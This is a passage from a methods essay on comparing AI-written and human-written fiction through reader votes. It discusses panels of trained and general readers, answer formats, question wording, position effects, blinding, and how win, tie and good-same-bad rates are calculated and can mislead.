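The paper concludes that the trained readers switched their preference because fine-tuning removed these quirks, but the evidence does not fully support this. Before fine-tuning, nearly every AI passage scored close to 1 and nearly every human passage close to 0, so the Pangram score gave almost the same information as authorship. The estimated penalty, in log-odds, was −2.01 for a high score and −2.02 for AI authorship. Trained readers may have disliked anything that distinguishes these models' writing from people's, whether or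 not a detector picks it up. After fine-tuning, Pangram flagged only one passage out of 30, too few to measure a penalty well. Clichés are a plausible part of the explanation, and trained readers did complain about them, but by the study's estimate they explain only about a sixth of the link between Pangram scores and readers' preferences.

### What the passages could not test

Readers can judge voice and skill with sentences from a 450-word passage, but not whether a writer can build a plot, develop a character over time or prepare an ending, and in this experiment the summary supplied the events anyway. The human writers were also imitating someone else's style from the same 20 samples as the prompted models, whereas the fine-tuned models had trained on an author's complete works. The researchers did not compare the AI with the original author, because readers might have recognized the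 book.

When a fine-tuned model left out part of the summary or copied the author's wording, the researchers generated another passage. They then had GPT-4o correct spelling, grammar and awkward or illogical phrasing so that these slips would not influence readers. The human version of the Kant passage still contains the misspelling "fanatasizing". This unequal treatment probably made little difference overall, but it can change the result of a close comparison.

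The three models date from 2024. Models from late 2026 are much stronger, so trained readers may not reject prompted text from current models.

### Why studies disagree about human and AI stories

In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had people compare 100 human narratives with 100 by language models, and the human one won in 88 pairs. In the study by Klinge and colleagues, 67% of 505 votes went to the AI story. The designs of the two studies differ in nearly every respect.

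| | Lu and colleagues | Klinge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Film plots | Complete stories of about 500 words |
| Human side | Plots from an existing collection, without the best-known films | Ten winning entries from a flash fiction contest |
| AI side | Plots by language models, from the same collection | Stories by GPT-4o, from a premise taken from each human story |
| Readers | 18 "well-trained" annotators | 101 people from Prolific |
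| Question | Which is more creative? | Which did you enjoy more? |
| Unit counted | 100 pairs, by majority | 505 single votes on 10 pairs |

Any of these differences could explain part of the gap. Lu and colleagues told readers to consider how predictable the plot was and how original its events were. A reader could find the human plot more original and still prefer to watch the other film. Klinge and colleagues found a similar split when they also asked their readers which story was kitschier. Among readers who took "kitsch" to mean sentimental or emotionally manipulative writing, 85.1% of votes named the AI story as kitschier. Yet however readers defined kitsch, around 60% to 72% of their votes named the AI story as more enjoyable.

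Chakrabarty and colleagues isolated the effect of the readers by having two panels judge the same texts. Their results for prompted GPT-4o resemble those of both conflicting studies. General readers chose the AI passage 62% of the time, close to the 67% in the kitsch study, and trained readers chose the human passage 81% of the time, not far from the 88% in the other study. A change of readers can therefore produce a conflict of this size. Whether it produced this one is less clear, because the "well-trained" annotators may have been trained for the task but not in writing.

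Ismayilzada and colleagues found a similar divide when they had 60 ordinary people and 60 models write stories of about five sentences around three given words. The 96 raters from the public scored the models' stories as more creative. The two experts' scores mostly agreed with automatic measures, which put the human stories ahead on novelty, surprise and diversity. The public's scores were related to features such as the number of words, and the experts' scores more to complexity of meaning. This suggests that trained and general readers can disagree even when the human stories are not by professional writers, although the study had only two experts, and the public rated only 273 of the 431 stories.

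Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that differences between readers largely explain why such studies conflict. They combined five data sets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, vocabulary, range of topics and changes of mood. Nobody had voted on pairs, so they used each reader's scores to determine which of two stories the reader had rated higher. They then trained a separate model for each reader to predict those preferences from the differences between the stories' features. The model also estimates how much each feature contributes to its predictions.

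The researchers grouped readers by these estimates and found two types. One consisted mostly of lay readers, whose preferences depended more on readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. The other consisted mostly of critics and professional writers, whose preferences depended more on range of topics, rhythm and mood. Literature students fell into both groups. This split fits the reasons that Chakrabarty and Dhillon collected, but it has a serious weakness as an explanation of conflicting results, because no panel read another panel's stories. Four of the data sets show the problem.

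| Readers | Human authors | AI authors | AI preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Average writers | A small fine-tuned model | 57.6% |
| 10 literature students | Writing students | 12 language models | 23.0% |
| 6 critics and other literary experts | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| 7 critics and writers | Authors published in *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

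The readers become more expert down the table, but the human authors also become more accomplished. The early models in the last row might have lost heavily to *New Yorker* stories whoever the readers were.

The division of readers into two types has the same weakness, because it may partly reflect differences between the story collections. Suppose the human stories in one data set are better and also happen to have more changes of mood. These changes will then help predict the preferences of everyone who read that data set, even readers who paid no attention to mood. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their models can identify associations but not establish causes.

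In the experiment with two panels, changing the readers affected GPT-4o's win rate on quality about as much as changing the text. The rate was 19% when trained readers judged prompted text. It rose to 62% when general readers judged prompted text, and to 58% when trained readers judged fine-tuned text. The gap between the panels shrank from 43 points with prompted text to 12 with fine-tuned text, so no fixed correction can turn a public result into an estimate of how writers would judge the text.

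### What a mixed panel can hide

A win rate that combines different kinds of reader can hide a disagreement between them. The table of votes in the invented data set doesn't record who cast which vote. Suppose one of the three readers is a trained writer and the other two are members of the public. The following division of the votes is one of many that fit the table.

| Readers | Votes for A | Ties | Votes for B |
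|---|---|---|---|
| One trained writer | 17 | 8 | 25 |
| Two members of the public | 49 | 22 | 29 |
| All three | 66 | 30 | 54 |

Model A leads Model B by 44% to 36% overall, but the writer prefers B by 50% to 34%. A leads only because the public casts two votes for every one the writer casts. With two writers and one member of the public, B could have come out ahead.

Chakrabarty and colleagues pooled their readers in this way when they compared results for individual authors. The fine-tuned models won most of the quality votes for 28 of the 30 authors. But each author's result came from 63 votes by general readers and nine by trained ones, so it mainly reflects general readers' preferences. Reporting a separate win rate for each panel avoids this problem, although nine votes per author would be too few to conclude much about trained readers.

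### Screening and training readers

Paid readers earn more per hour if they read less, so researchers need some way to check who has read the stories. In a 2021 study by Karpinska and colleagues, Mechanical Turk workers gave human and GPT-2 stories similar scores, which suggests that some workers read carelessly. But carelessness cannot be the whole explanation, because the scores differed more once workers saw both types together. The finding is also too old, and too specific to one website, to show how carefully people on today's panels read.

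Reading time is a simple check on whether people read the stories. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. Reading two 450-word passages in that time would require a speed of 1,800 words a minute, against a normal speed of around 240, so the rule catches only people who barely looked. In the kitsch study, readers took an average of 22 minutes to read about 5,000 words, or roughly 225 words a minute. That is reassuring, though an average can include some people who skimmed and others who left the page open without reading. A minimum time that rises with story length would work better than a fixed one.

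Chakrabarty and colleagues also required a few sentences of explanation with every vote. They flagged readers for possible exclusion if the explanations were generic, off topic or inconsistent with the vote. Requiring explanations makes careless voting harder but adds time and cost. It may also change some votes, since readers who must justify a choice could favour the story that is easier to write about.

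Screening people by how they vote is risky. If researchers drop everyone who likes a story the researchers consider bad, the remaining "public" panel will share the researchers' taste. A factual question about the plot, such as which character finds a letter, tests attention without testing taste. Researchers should set the exclusion rules before they see the results and report how many people each rule removed.

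Training readers can also change what a panel measures. Practice with the voting form does no harm, but members of the public who have just been taught to spot clichés no longer represent what the public likes. Definitions help when a question contains an ambiguous word. In a pilot study, Klinge and colleagues asked 60 people which story was kitschier without defining the term, and 50.7% of the votes named the AI story. The votes split almost evenly because readers had opposite ideas of kitsch, not because they were indifferent. Those who associated it with emotionally charged writing named the AI story in 68.2% of votes, compared with 31.0% among those who thought it meant bad art. In the main study, the researchers therefore had each reader first choose one of four definitions.

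### Readers who let AI vote for them

Some online readers may now leave the work to a language model. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, who reported that crowd workers widely used language models for paid writing tasks. Choosing between two stories is a different task, so their finding doesn't show how many votes come from chatbots. But a reader can easily paste both stories into a chatbot and copy its choice, and an AI agent with a web browser could complete the whole survey.

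Votes cast by chatbots would probably favor the AI stories. In the study by Ismayilzada and colleagues, three language models acting as judges rated AI stories as more creative than human ones, just as the public did. Suppose that real readers are evenly split and that chatbots choose the AI story 80% of the time. If chatbots cast a fifth of the votes, the AI's win rate rises from 50% to 56%. The public would seem to like AI writing more than it does, and the gap between general and trained readers would look wider than it is.

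Chakrabarty and colleagues ran all the written explanations through Pangram, an AI-text detector, and excluded anyone whose explanation it flagged. This can catch people who paste in a chatbot's answer, but it misses those who copy the chatbot's choice and explain it in their own words, and a few sentences give a detector little text to judge. It can also exclude a reader who chose unaided and used AI only to tidy up the explanation. A stronger check is to have a small group of similar people read some of the same pairs in a supervised room. If the AI stories do much worse there than online, the researchers have reason to doubt the online votes.

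## Putting the question: wording, ties, order and blinding

The same readers comparing the same stories can give different results depending on how the question is worded, which answers they can choose, which story comes first and what the voting page reveals about who wrote each one.

### Answer formats and what a tie means

Many people finish two competent stories without a clear favourite. What they do next depends on the answers available.

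| Format | Options | What a reader with no preference does |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A, B | Guesses, or follows a habit such as choosing the story on the left |
| Three options | A, about the same, B | Chooses the tie |
| Two kinds of tie | A, B, both good, both bad | Chooses a tie according to how good the stories were |
| Five levels | A clearly, A slightly, tie, B slightly, B clearly | Chooses the tie, or "slightly" on a faint leaning |

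A forced choice can pick up small preferences that readers would otherwise not bother to report. But a reader with no preference still has to pick a story, and that vote looks the same as one based on a preference. In the invented data set, 66 votes went to A, 54 went to B and 30 were ties. If the same readers had been forced to choose, the result would have depended on how those 30 votes split. An even split would have given A 81 votes to 69, or 54%. If 24 of the 30 had gone to A, its share would have been 60%, and if 24 had gone to B, B would have won by 78 to 72.

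A tie option means readers don't have to invent a preference, but it also lets a hurried reader skip the effort of comparing two long stories. Careful readers may choose a tie because the stories are alike, because one has the better plot and the other the better prose and they can't decide which matters more, or because they disliked both. Researchers who see only "tie" can't tell these cases apart.

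Separate options for "both good" and "both bad" recover some information about absolute quality, which comparisons normally lack. Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on chatbots' answers, has offered "tie" and "both are bad" as separate buttons. But this combines two questions, so a reader who finds both stories poor but slightly prefers one can report either the preference or the poor quality, not both. It is cleaner to ask which story the reader preferred and then, separately, whether either was any good.

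Singh and colleagues used five levels in their comparison of 30 pairs. This format can show that A won more votes while B won more of the strong ones, and researchers can merge the levels into three afterwards. But readers may disagree about where "slightly better" ends and "clearly better" begins, which brings back a problem that comparisons were meant to avoid.

Huot and colleagues offered three options, and neither study gave the same pairs to other readers in a different format, so their results can't show how many ties would have become preferences under a forced choice. A pilot study could test this by randomly giving half the readers a forced choice and the other half a tie option. If undecided readers choose at random when forced, the forced-choice win rate should be close to wins plus half the ties, which is 54% in the invented data. A rate of 60%, with enough votes to rule out chance,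 would suggest that undecided readers lean towards A.

As a compromise, researchers can let readers call a tie and then ask those who do which story they would keep if they had to choose. This records both the tie and any leaning. It also makes a tie less attractive as a shortcut, because it takes an extra click.

### "Better", "more enjoyable" and "more creative"

Readers asked which story is "better" have to choose their own standard. One may judge the craft, another how much fun the story was, and a third how well it followed the prompt. "Which did you enjoy more?" is about the reader's own reaction, which the reader knows best. "More creative" usually suggests something new or unexpected, so a strange story with a dull middle might win on creativity and lose on enjoyment.

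*SWAG* (Pei, El-Refai and colleagues, 2024) got very different answers about the same stories. In its system, one language model writes a story paragraph by paragraph, and another chooses what happens next from 30 instructions, such as "add suspense" or "add a flashback". In one comparison, Llama-2-7B, a small open model, wrote with this guidance and the stronger GPT-3.5 wrote without it. Readers answered three questions about 50 pairs of stories.

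| Question | Guided Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| More interesting overall | 62% | 32% | 6% |
| More suspense and surprise | 56% | 30% | 16% |
| More coherent and consistent plot | 34% | 36% | 30% |

(The middle row adds up to 102% in the paper.) The researchers would have reported a clear win if they had asked only about interest, and a draw if they had asked only about coherence. The question about suspense and surprise also favours the guided system in a way, because part of what the system does is add suspense and plot twists. That question tests whether the guidance worked, while the question about interest is closer to asking whether readers liked the result.

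Researchers often ask for an overall preference and for verdicts on separate qualities. Huot and colleagues asked about four qualities:

- **Plot:** whether the story has a recognizable structure, events that move it forward and no inconsistencies.
- **Creativity:** whether the characters, themes and images are engaging, whether the story avoids clichés, and whether it adds original elements to the prompt.
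- **Development:** whether the characters and setting have enough detail to be believable.
- **Language use:** whether the language is varied, uses literary devices to good effect and avoids bland repetition.

Readers then said which story they preferred, considering whether it was interesting, engaging, funny or emotionally rich. For each of the five questions, they could answer that A was better, B was better or the two were about the same.

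Asking about preference separately makes sense because a reader can admire one story and enjoy the other more. The questions on qualities are less clear because a quality such as "creativity" has several parts. If one story has livelier characters but a more conventional plot, the reader has to weigh the two or call a tie. Narrower questions would be easier to answer, but a questionnaire with 12 of them would tire readers.

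Instructions can also limit what readers take into account. Huot and colleagues told readers to judge the writing, not how well it followed the prompt, and to pay little attention to the requested number of words. One prompt in the collection asks for 850 to 900 words. Some of their systems averaged about 3,000 words a story, while the human writers averaged about 1,400. Length would matter to an editor with limited space, and those systems might have done worse if readers had been asked how well the stories followed the prompt.

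Readers who are asked separate questions about a story may not judge each quality separately. A reader who loved a story will tend to think that its plot, characters and language were better too, a tendency psychologists call the halo effect. This may be why Motwani and colleagues' trained model won on all seven questions, though the training may also have improved the stories in every respect.

The halo effect has limits, though, since readers can evidently favor a story for one quality without favoring it for every other. When Pei and colleagues compared Llama-2's guided stories with its unguided ones, readers gave the guided stories 90% of the votes for suspense and surprise but only 48% for coherence.

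The order of the questions also matters. Huot and colleagues asked about the four qualities first, so readers had just judged features such as plot and language when they were asked which story they preferred. They may have added up their four verdicts instead of reporting which story they enjoyed. If the overall preference comes first, earlier questions can't influence it, but readers may choose later answers to justify it. The overall preference should come first when it is the main result. If the separate qualities matter most, different readers can answer different questions, which prevents one answer from influencing the next but requires more readers.

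### Reading or skimming

Pei and colleagues asked their readers for only high-level judgements and told them to "quickly skim" both stories. The stories could be up to 5,000 words long, and the researchers expected people to spend at most ten minutes on each. To finish the longest stories in that time, people would have to read 500 words a minute, about twice normal reading speed.

A person who skims can tell whether the premise is appealing, whether the prose is clumsy and whether much happens. Contradictions, forgotten clues and endings the story hasn't set up are much easier to miss. In the one guided story that the paper prints in full, by GPT-4, rebels are fighting in catacombs beneath a city when their leader sees an enemy ship looming in the sky. Someone skimming will take in the rebellion, the battle and the ship, but may well not notice that the leader couldn't see the sky from underground.

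This weakens the paper's conclusion that guidance makes stories more exciting with little or no loss of coherence. The votes on excitement are more believable because readers can easily spot twists even when reading quickly. The tie rates are consistent with this. Averaged over the study's 12 comparisons, readers called a tie 12% of the time on interest, 14% on suspense and surprise, and 26% on coherence. The stories may have differed less in coherence, but readers who had skimmed may also have had little basis for judging it, and coherence was the last of the three questions.

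Many people skim fiction online, so a website that wants to know which stories catch visitors' attention could reasonably ask for quick votes based on first impressions. For questions about plot, it is better to pay for careful reading. Pei and colleagues paid an estimated $18 an hour. At that rate, skimming two of the longest stories would cost up to $6 per reader and reading them at a normal speed would cost about $12.50, so the same budget would buy careful votes on about half as many pairs.

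Huot and colleagues limited their readers to five pairs per sitting because the work was tiring. Reading a 3,000-word story and a 1,200-word story takes about 18 minutes, so five such pairs would take an hour and a half. Some readers commented on stock phrases and repeated paragraphs, which suggests that at least those readers were paying attention.

Reading times and factual questions can catch careless reading here too. Timing each story separately helps, because a reader who spent twelve minutes on the first story and three on the second has hardly compared them. The questions should be about the last part of each story, since a question about the opening would not show whether the reader got any further. Announcing the questions in the instructions also gives people a reason to finish.

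A reader can remember a story's ending and still have missed a contradiction. To test for this, researchers can include a few pairs of identical stories, with the middle paragraphs of one out of order. If readers choose the intact version only about half the time, their votes on coherence in the other pairs are very little evidence of which story is more coherent.

### Left and right

Readers may favour the story on the left because they read it with fresh attention, or the one on the right because they remember it better. If one model's stories always appear on the same side, any such preference raises or lowers that model's win rate.

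Suppose that a share h of the votes go to the left-hand story out of habit. Among the remaining votes, which reflect real preferences, a share p go to model A. A's win rate is then

- (1 − h)p + h if A's story is always on the left,
- (1 − h)p if it is always on the right,
- (1 − h)p + h/2 if it appears on each side half the time.

With p at 70% and h at 20%, these come to 76%, 56% and 66%. Mixing the order stops the habit from favouring either model, but A still gets 66% instead of 70%, because the habitual votes split evenly between the two.

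The first two rates differ by exactly h, so researchers can estimate the habit from their own data by comparing A's win rate on the left with its win rate on the right. They need many votes to do this well, because with 75 independent votes on each side, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 8 points.

A coin toss for each of 50 pairs could easily put A's story on the left 30 times. It is better to fix the number at 25, or to show every pair in both orders to different readers. With three readers per pair, two will see one order and one will see the other, so the order that two readers see should alternate from pair to pair.

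Order effects are easier to study with automatic judges, because a program can judge the same pair twice without remembering the first time. When Huot and colleagues reversed the order, their automatic judge chose the same story 90.2% of the time. In a similar test by Singh and colleagues, the judge's verdict on creative quality stayed the same in 25 of 30 pairs. Some of the changes may be due to ordinary inconsistency rather than position. Human readers remember stories, so researchers have to compare votes from different readers who saw the stories in different orders.

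Stories a person read earlier in the session can also affect their vote. Someone who has already read two stories about a ghost who gives business advice will probably find the third less original, whoever wrote it. Huot and colleagues arranged the work so that nobody judged the same prompt twice.

### Hiding the author

Readers should not know which model wrote which story, or whether a person wrote one of them. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg tested whether beliefs about authorship affect readers' judgments in *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026). They had 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. They told some participants that a person had written the story and others that ChatGPT had, sometimes falsely. The participants then rated the story's quality and how absorbing it was.

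The ChatGPT stories scored 6% higher on quality and 8% higher on engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026). They scored a further 3% higher when participants believed a person had written them. Stories labelled as human-written did better whoever had actually written them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*.

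The label's effect is the firmer of the two findings, because the same stories appeared with both labels. The advantage of the ChatGPT stories depends on only three stories from each side. Readers in this experiment rated stories rather than comparing two, so a 3% difference in ratings doesn't translate into a particular change in win rate. The label's effect might well be larger in a head-to-head comparison, where readers would see "human" and "AI" next to each other.

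Other experiments also found that labels affect readers' judgements. In 16 experiments with 27,491 people, Raj, Berg and Seamans found that participants consistently gave creative writing lower marks when they believed that AI had produced it (summary reprinted in Lewis, *Selling Advice*, 2026). In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025), labels shifted people's judgements by 13.7 percentage points, and people judged identical features of a text in opposite ways depending on the supposed author. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which people found the same metaphors more meaningful when they thought a famous poet, rather than a computer program, had written them.

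Labelling a story as human or AI writing can change what people say about it without changing what they do. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people a short story that ChatGPT had written in the style of the fiction writer Jason Brown, labelled as either human or AI writing. They asked participants to assess the story, then asked how much money and work they would give to finish reading it. People said they preferred human writing, but most put in the same time and money whichever label they saw, as the two researchers explained in Stuff (2025). Hiding the author is therefore especially important when a study asks for opinions, as nearly all comparisons of stories do.

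Blinding readers takes more than leaving out the names. A model may begin with "Here is your story" or put headings in bold, and a human writer may leave typing errors. Researchers should remove introductory remarks and use the same layout for both stories, without correcting the prose. The instructions can also reveal who wrote a story. Pei and colleagues told readers that AI had written both stories in every pair. That might have made readers less generous, but it gave them no reason to prefer one story to the other. In a comparison of human and AI stories, saying this about only one of them would invalidate the test.

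Readers can still guess who wrote a story when it has no label. In two further experiments, Sears and Weisberg showed 905 people a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and asked which one a person had written, not which was better. Participants chose correctly about 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. They did better if they knew AI systems well, but not if they knew fiction well.

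At 39% accuracy, most participants took ChatGPT's story for the human one. If readers in a blind comparison made the same mistake and gave extra credit for human authorship, the AI story would get that credit. Readers may also assume that a person wrote whichever story they liked more. Researchers can ask readers to guess, but only after the last vote of the session, because the question makes them look for signs of AI in later stories.

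### A sample questionnaire

This questionnaire is for members of the public comparing complete stories of about 1,000 words. The page labels the stories Story 1 and Story 2, so that readers don't confuse a story's position with the model that wrote it. Each model's story comes first equally often.

*Both stories answer the prompt at the top of the page. Please read each one to the end before you answer. Questions 1 to 6 are about your own opinion and have no right answers. Question 7 asks how each story ends.*

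1. Which story did you enjoy more? (Story 1 / Story 2 / No preference)
2. Only after "No preference": if you could keep just one, which would it be? (Story 1 / Story 2)
3. Only after "No preference": what made it hard to choose? (They were much alike / Each was better in its own way / I disliked both / I couldn't tell)
4. Which of these stories would you have been glad to find in a magazine? (Both / Only Story 1 / Only Story 2 / Neither)
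5. Which story was harder to predict? (Story 1 / Story 2 / About the same / Can't say)
6. In which story did the events fit together better? (Story 1 / Story 2 / About the same / Can't say)
7. What happens to the main character at the end of Story 1? And at the end of Story 2? (Four possible answers for each)

After the last pair of the session:

8. Who do you think wrote each of the last two stories? (A person / AI / Don't know)
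9. Had you read any of today's stories before? (Yes / No / Not sure)

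## Turning votes into win, tie and loss rates

Researchers reduce readers' votes to a few percentages. In the invented data set, A has 66 votes, B has 54 and 30 are ties, so A's result could accurately be reported as 44%, 54%, 55% or 64%, depending on how ties are counted. Merging the three votes on each pair produces more figures, and researchers call several of them a "win rate".

### Counting single votes

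The common counting rules are formulas that use a model's wins (W), ties (T) and losses (L), and their total (N).

| Measure | Formula | Model A |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | W / N | 44% |
| Tie rate | T / N | 20% |
| Loss rate | L / N | 36% |
| Half-credit win rate | (W + T/2) / N | 54% |
| Win rate among decisive votes | W / (W + L) | 55% |
| Net preference | (W − L) / N | +8 points |
| Non-loss rate | (W + T) / N | 64% |

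The half-credit rate is always 50% plus half the net preference, so either can be calculated from the other. Both count ties, but the rate among decisive votes leaves them out. It therefore lies further from 50% than the half-credit rate, unless the result is exactly even or there are no ties. With 20% ties the two rates differ by only one point here, but the gap grows as ties become more common.

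The non-loss rate counts a tie as a success for both models. A's rate is 64% and B's is 56%, so both are above half. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses this measure for 30 office tasks in Chinese. People compared the work of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max with that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 without knowing which was which. The report gives DeepSeek's model a non-loss rate of 63% and concludes that it outperformed Opus. But that rate alone means only that Opus won 37% of the comparisons. DeepSeek's model may have won 60% and tied 3%, or it may have won 30% and tied 33%, in which case it would have lost more often than it won.

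### Why a win rate needs its tie rate

A 30% win rate alone doesn't show whether a model is ahead or behind. The model is clearly ahead if it tied 60% of its comparisons and lost 10%, but clearly behind if it tied none and lost 70%.

*DeepSeek-V4* comes close to the first case when it compares the new model's answers to 956 search questions with those of its predecessor, V3.2. It also compares the new model's creative writing in Chinese, most of it fiction, with that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The report gives the raw counts, so anyone can apply the other rules.

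| | Search answers, against V3.2 | Quality of creative writing, against Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Wins, ties, losses | 269, 588, 99 | 2,198, 5, 634 |
| Win rate | 28.1% | 77.5% |
| Half-credit win rate | 58.9% | 77.6% |
| Win rate among decisive votes | 73.1% | 77.6% |
| Non-loss rate | 89.6% | 77.7% |
| Net preference | +17.8 points | +55.1 points |

For the search answers, the win rate ranges from 28% to 90% depending on the rule for counting ties. With 61.5% of comparisons tied, two equally good models would each win only about 19%, so 28.1% is better than even, although a reader used to treating 50% as even would see it as a heavy defeat. The rule hardly matters for creative writing, because there were almost no ties.

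It isn't clear why the tie rates differ so much. Two versions of a search assistant may often find the same facts, while two stories nearly always differ in some way that gives a judge a reason to prefer one. The judges of the writing may also have been told to avoid ties. The report calls this an internal evaluation and doesn't say who the judges were or what instructions they had.

Raw counts also help readers notice missing comparisons. The row for fiction lists 836 items, but its wins, ties and losses add up to 832. Across all types of writing, nine of more than 2,800 items have no verdict. That makes no practical difference here, but nine missing verdicts would matter in a study of 50 pairs.

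### Merging the votes on each pair

When several readers judge a pair, researchers often merge their votes into a majority label, the outcome that more than half of the readers chose. In the invented data set, at least two of the three readers preferred A's story in 23 pairs, preferred B's in 16 and called a tie in 5. In the remaining 6 pairs, each reader chose a different outcome, so there was no majority. Researchers can count these splits as ties, drop them or use a different merging rule.

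| Merging rule | A wins | Ties | B wins | Net preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: count all 150 votes | 44% | 20% | 36% | +8 points |
| Majority, with three-way splits as ties | 46% | 22% | 32% | +14 points |
| Majority, without the three-way splits (44 pairs) | 52% | 11% | 36% | +16 points |
| The story with more votes wins, ignoring tie votes | 50% | 14% | 36% | +14 points |
| All three readers must agree, otherwise a tie | 16% | 74% | 10% | +6 points |

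A's win rate ranges from 16% to 52% on the same votes. The second rule also raises A's half-credit rate from 54% to 57% and its win rate among decisive outcomes from 55% to 59%.

Most of the extra lead comes from close pairs. In nine pairs, two readers preferred A's story and one preferred B's. These pairs contributed 18 votes for A and 9 for B, but after merging they count as nine wins for A. The reverse happened in only four pairs, so merging discarded nine votes for B and four for A.

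Merging tends to enlarge a lead even without such an imbalance. Suppose that there are no ties and that each reader independently has a 60% chance of preferring A's story in any pair. A then wins 60% of the votes. It wins a majority of three readers if all three choose it or exactly two do:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

That is 64.8% of pairs. With nine readers per pair, it would be about 73%. A researcher could therefore raise the reported win rate by hiring more readers per pair, even if the models and the readers' tastes stayed the same. If readers always agreed, merging their votes would not change the win rate, because every pair would already be unanimous.

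Merging each pair's votes can even reverse a result. Suppose all three readers prefer A's story in four pairs, and two of the three prefer B's in another six. A has 18 of the 30 votes, or 60%, but B wins six of the ten pairs by majority.

A merged table also hides how divided the readers were, because it gives each pair a single label. Of the 39 invented pairs with a winner, 13 were unanimous, 13 had one reader who called a tie, and 13 had one reader who preferred the losing story.

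Counting votes estimates how often a single reader would prefer model A's story, while counting majorities estimates how often a panel of the same size would choose it. Counting majorities makes sense if readers are all trying to detect the same thing and sometimes make mistakes, as when they look for contradictions in a plot. When readers are asked which story they enjoyed more, a minority vote is usually a real preference, not a mistake, so the vote count should take priority.

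A plain vote count gives more weight to pairs with more votes. To avoid this, researchers can calculate the shares of wins, ties and losses within each pair and average them over the pairs. This method keeps the minority votes and counts every pair equally. In the invented data set, it gives the same 44%, 20% and 36% as the plain count because every pair has three votes.

### Ties that no reader chose

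Some counting rules themselves create ties. Singh and colleagues turned readers' average scores out of 5 into wins, ties and losses for 50 pairs of stories. On originality, the story from the complete prompt scored higher in 27 pairs, lower in 18 and the same in 5, a net preference of 18 percentage points. But the two sets of stories had similar averages, 3.26 and 3.07, and the uncertainty interval for the difference includes zero.

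With three readers, a story can win a pair because one reader gave it a single extra point. A tie means only that the averages are equal, which can happen even if every reader gave the two stories different scores.

Automatic comparisons often use a similar rule. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), a language model judges each pair of creative responses twice, with the order reversed the second time. A response wins only if the judge picks it both times, and any disagreement counts as a tie. The judge's instructions strongly discourage ties, so most ties probably come from these disagreements.

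This rule can change the figures a lot. Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of choosing A's story on each run, and the two runs are independent. It chooses A twice in 36% of pairs and B twice in 16%, and the other 48% are ties. A's win rate is 36% of all pairs, or 69% of the decisive ones, although the judge chose A's story in 60% of runs. Real judges are more consistent from one run to the next, so the effect is normally smaller. The rule stops a judge that always picks the first story from producing wins, but the resulting ties measure the judge's inconsistency, not how similar the stories are.

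### The good-same-bad score

Several Chinese laboratories report a good-same-bad (GSB) score. A reader labels the new system's output "good" if it is better than the rival's (a win), "same" if the two are equal (a tie) and "bad" if it is worse (a loss). Below, G, S and B stand for the number of each label.

The Kling team at the Chinese company Kuaishou explains its version in *Kling-MotionControl Technical Report* (2026). The system animates a character in a picture by copying the movements in a video. For each of 150 test cases, participants independently compared its result with a rival's, and a majority vote decided the label. The team then calculated

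GSB = (G + S) / (B + S)

so a score above 1 favours the new system. *Reg-DPO* (2025), another study of generated video, uses the same formula. In the invented data set, A scores 96/84, or 1.14, when every vote counts. It scores 34/27, or 1.26, after merging by majority with three-way splits as ties.

Adding the ties to both sides moves the ratio closer to 1. A score of 1.06 can come from 10% good, 85% same and 5% bad, where the new system won twice as often as it lost. It can also come from 51.5% good and 48.5% bad with no ties, a nearly even result. The ratio therefore has the same weakness as a win rate reported without a tie rate.

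Kling's highest overall score was 16.25, against Runway Act-Two. No split of 150 cases into good, same and bad gives a ratio that rounds to 16.25. The team may have left out some cases, perhaps those without a majority, or calculated the score from rounded percentages. The lead is large either way, but we would need the raw counts to know which explanation is right.

Two papers about search products, *Proactive Guidance of Multi-Turn Conversation in Industrial Search* (2025) and *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026), use the same three labels but report the net preference, (G − B) / N. An even result is 0 on that scale and 1 on Kling's, so readers need the formula to interpret a "GSB score".

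*TeleBoost* (2026), a study of a video generator, is more helpful because it gives three measures for each question. It calls the rate among decisive votes the "WinRate". The tie rate can be recovered from its figures: if d is the rate among decisive votes and m is the net preference, both written as fractions, then

tie rate = 1 − m / (2d − 1)

The last column of the table comes from this formula.

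| Question | Win rate among decisive votes | Half-credit win rate | Net preference | Implied tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 58.7% | 52.2% | +4.4 points | 75% |
| Motion | 70.7% | 62.5% | +24.9 points | 40% |
| Match to the prompt | 77.4% | 62.2% | +24.1 points | 56% |
| Preservation of subjects | 63.3% | 54.2% | +8.2 points | 69% |
| Overall | 71.2% | 66.4% | +32.7 points | 23% |

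The paper describes the results for visual quality as a stable improvement, with a win rate above 58%. That rate leaves out ties, which made up three quarters of the judgements. Across all comparisons, the new system won about 15% and lost about 10%. Leaving out ties also changes which result looks strongest. Matching the prompt has the highest win rate among decisive votes, but the overall question has the highest net preference because far fewer people called a tie on it.

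### Two published comparisons

*Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of limiting a language model's choice of words. Both remove unlikely options before the model picks its next piece of text at random. Min-k cuts the ranked options at the steepest drop in score near the top, while top-nσ sets its cutoff from the highest score and the spread of all the scores. Four native English speakers compared 200 pairs of texts, half from a Llama model and half from a Qwen model, and the paper reports the outcomes for each model.

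| | Llama | Qwen | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-k wins, ties, losses | 41, 26, 33 | 34, 32, 34 | 75, 58, 67 |
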